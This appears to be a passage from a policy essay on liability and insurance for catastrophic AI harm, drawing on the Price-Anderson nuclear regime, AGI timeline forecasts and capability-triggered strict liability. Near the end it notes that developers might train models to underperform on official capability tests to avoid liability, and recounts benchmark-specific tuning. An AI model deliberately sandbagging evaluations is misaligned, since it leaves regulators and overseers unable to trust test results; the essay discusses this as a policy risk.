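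Trout expects insurers to improve safety too. A single pool of insurers sells all American nuclear liability cover and inspects the plants. Operators also belong to an industry safety body, which once got senior executives at a power company dismissed by telling the board they had ignored warnings. In the later *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout concludes that a similar insurer for AI is unlikely to appear unless the law requires developers to insure against catastrophes. He works for an AI insurance company, which might benefit from such a law, though he says it did not fund the research.

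*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that private companies cover the first layers of loss from an AI catastrophe and the government covers the rest. In return, the government could set conditions on developers and insurers. The proposal describes the nuclear system as having a government-funded third layer, but large reactors have had no such guarantee since 1982. Its plan is therefore closer to the 1957 Act than to the present nuclear system.

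Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries they studied, but concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. The comparison has other weaknesses:

- Instruments can detect a radioactive release. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", and these would be especially difficult if criminals used a model for only part of an attack.
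- The nuclear pool spreads $15 billion across 95 reactors, or about $158 million each. If five AI developers had to raise the same amount, each would owe $3 billion. With Trout's $200 billion, each would owe $40 billion.
- A reactor needs a licence, and the government can make insurance a condition of it. American developers do not need a licence to train a model, and once they publish one, other people can copy it.
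- A reactor usually can't operate after a severe accident. An AI developer might be able to keep selling the model that caused one, so it has less to lose besides the compensation.

The lack of past losses is a weaker objection, because nuclear insurers had no record of losses when they started either. But they limited their cover to what they could afford, so Congress had to promise a large amount of public money in 1957.

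### The chance that general AI arrives first

Suppose a legislature starts work at the end of 2026 on a law that will apply eight years later. That is about twice as long as the European product rules took. For each lead time, the last two columns of the table show the chance that general AI arrives before the law applies, estimated by linear interpolation between the forecasts' published points.

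| Forecast | What has to happen | Points used | Four-year lead time | Eight-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 | 36% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 16% | 24% |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | 20% by 2039 | 6% | 12% |

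The LEAP figures are the roughest, because they assume that the probability rises steadily from zero at the end of 2026. The AI Impacts figures have two errors that roughly cancel. Some of the survey's probability was for years that have since passed without HLMI, which makes 24% too high. But the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2042 in the newer survey, which makes 24% too low.

These forecasts also describe different events, so averaging them would not give the chance of any one event. Part of the gap between 50% and 12% comes from LEAP's stricter test and the time the panel would need to agree. A legislature may care about a different event, such as the first AI able to cause a disaster without human help. That AI could exist before any of these definitions is met, and then all three figures would be too low for the event the legislature cares about.

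Shortening the lead time helps most if general AI is likely to come soon. Halving it reduces the chance of being too late by 14 percentage points under Alexander's forecast, but by only about six under LEAP's.

### Too early or too late

The legislature could instead pass a simple rule immediately. If general AI has not arrived by the end of 2034, that rule will have burdened companies and kept some useful products off the market for eight years with little benefit. If general AI arrives before then, a careful law that takes eight years to write will come too late to prevent or compensate for some of the harm.

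Let *p* be the chance that general AI arrives within the eight years, *E* the cost of a rule that comes too early and *L* the harm from one that comes too late. Passing the simple rule now is better if

p × L > (1 − p) × E

The better choice changes when *p* equals E / (E + L). With illustrative costs of $10 billion for acting too early (E) and $40 billion for acting too late (L), the threshold is 10/50, or 20%.

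| Forecast | Chance of general AI first | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 50% | $5 billion | $20 billion | Act now |
| AI Impacts | 24% | $7.6 billion | $9.6 billion | Act now |
| LEAP | 12% | $8.8 billion | $4.8 billion | Wait |

The legislature can therefore be right to act now even if it thinks general AI will probably arrive after 2034. Under the AI Impacts forecast, however, that result depends heavily on how well the simple rule would work. The calculation assumes the rule would prevent all $40 billion of harm. If it would prevent only half, acting now is better only if the chance of general AI by 2034 is above one in three, rather than one in five. The AI Impacts forecast is below one in three, so in that case the legislature should wait.

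The harm from being late is also very hard to estimate. If it were $1 trillion, acting now would be the better choice at any probability above about 1%, and all three forecasts are above that. A legislature could justify almost any rule this way by assuming a large enough disaster.

In their RAND review, which language models mostly drafted and the authors checked, Sarma and colleagues make the same criticism of arguments for planning around early dates. They accept that being unprepared could lead to severe safety failures, and that some early preparation would remain useful if general AI came late. But they warn that people easily overlook the drawbacks of early regulation because these are spread out and hard to see. Early regulation might favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers or prevent inventions that nobody will ever know about.

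### Policies that work for any date

Sarma and colleagues would start with policies that are useful whether general AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They want governments to employ technical experts, learn to test advanced systems and track their progress. They treat strict near-term safety requirements separately because these make sense only if general AI is close. A government that adopts such requirements should state which dates it assumes and reconsider those dates as evidence arrives.

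Liability rules can be divided the same way. A duty to keep safety records would help courts under every forecast, and requiring those records to be kept until claims expire would also help people whose injuries appear late. Strict liability for general AI, a pool of developers and a cap on compensation depend more on the date, because a legislature cannot set sensible amounts until it knows what the systems can do.

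For policies that depend on the date, Sarma and colleagues recommend watching for observable triggers. Their examples are AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to abandon plans that assume general AI is far away. If the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, AI will meet the research trigger long before an eight-year law applies.

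### Liability rules with triggers

A legislature could pass a liability rule now but have it apply only once AI reaches a stated capability. For example, developers might become strictly liable for any model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Until such a model exists, the rule would cost companies very little. If this condition reduced the cost of acting too early from $10 billion to $1 billion in the example above, acting now would be the better choice at any probability above 1/41, or about 2.4%. Even someone who trusted the LEAP forecast would then favour acting now.

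However, a trigger saves time only if the law is already in place. If legislators need eight years to agree on the trigger, then under Alexander's forecast there is still an even chance that general AI will arrive before they agree.

The Price-Anderson Act already has a trigger that depends on an event rather than a capability. When the NRC declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", victims no longer have to prove fault. Trout's Critical AI Occurrences would work in much the same way. He suggests defining them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as biological weapons), or harm to critical infrastructure. It is easier to verify damage than to test what a model might do, but people may already have been hurt by the time the trigger applies.

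Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. They argue that a threshold is hard to choose in advance, that people will dispute what it means when AI reaches it, and that the right response depends on circumstances. AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, but no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy.

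A trigger could instead start a review with a deadline. Once a model passed the test, a regulator might have six months to decide whether strict liability should apply. If the regulator made no decision, strict liability would take effect. The regulator could therefore use its judgement but could not delay indefinitely.

An expiry date would also make early action cheaper. If the simple rule cost the same each year and expired after four years unless the legislature renewed it, acting too early would cost $5 billion instead of $10 billion. Acting early would then be the better choice at probabilities above about 11%, which is just below the LEAP figure. This assumes legislators would renew the rule if general AI looked close, but they might not.

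The law should also specify what happens to existing models when it expires. It could follow the Price-Anderson Act and keep strict liability for models released while the law was in force, returning only later models to ordinary negligence. Otherwise, a developer could escape strict liability for a dangerous model by waiting for the law to expire.

Reviews should come early enough for legislators to act on them. The NRC's review came four years before the Act's expiry date, which gave Congress time to consider changes, though it made few. For AI, four years could be far too long. Sarma and colleagues warn that even yearly assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. A short review every few months could check whether the trigger still measured the right capability, and legislators could fully review the law only every second or third year.

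### Wrong categories and unreliable triggers

Early rules can divide a technology in ways that later make little sense. The Price-Anderson Act exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from contributing to the pool. The Congressional Research Service describes a NuScale plant design with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Six would produce 462 megawatts together, but because each is below the threshold, the plant would need at most $74 million of private insurance and its total liability would be limited to $560 million. A single 462-megawatt reactor would come under the $16.3 billion cap.

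Congress had already changed the Act in 2005 to deal with plants made up of several small reactors, but only for reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts. An AI law could fail in the same way if it applied strict liability only to models above a certain size, because a developer might combine several smaller models into an equally dangerous system. A definition based on what the whole system can do would avoid this problem but would be harder to apply than a size limit.

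Capability tests are also easy to manipulate. Sarma and colleagues recount how Meta tuned a version of one of its Llama 4 models specially for a public ranking and released a different version. Meta wanted a high score, but if high scores triggered liability, developers would have a reason to want low ones. They might train a model to do badly on the official test or avoid testing it for the relevant skill.

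Even a test conducted honestly can miss a dangerous capability. Users may find better ways to use a model after its release, and the most capable systems may exist only inside the companies that built them. Regulators would need access to unreleased models, and they would need tests that developers had not seen. They would have to replace those tests often, because leading benchmarks frequently stop distinguishing between the best models within two years.

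In the illustrative example, a test can be useful without being very reliable. If the test missed the capability 30% of the time, the rule would still prevent 70% of the $40 billion of harm, or $28 billion. With an early cost of $1 billion, the choice would still change at a probability of only 1/29, or about 3.4%. False alarms would raise that threshold because they would impose strict liability on models without the capability.

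Courts can correct some missed triggers after an accident. The law could let a victim show that a model already had the capability when it caused the harm, even if it had scored below the threshold in the official test. The developer would then be strictly liable, so it would have little to gain by hiding the capability. But a developer that never expected the rule to apply may not have bought enough insurance, and the victim might win a claim against a company that cannot pay.
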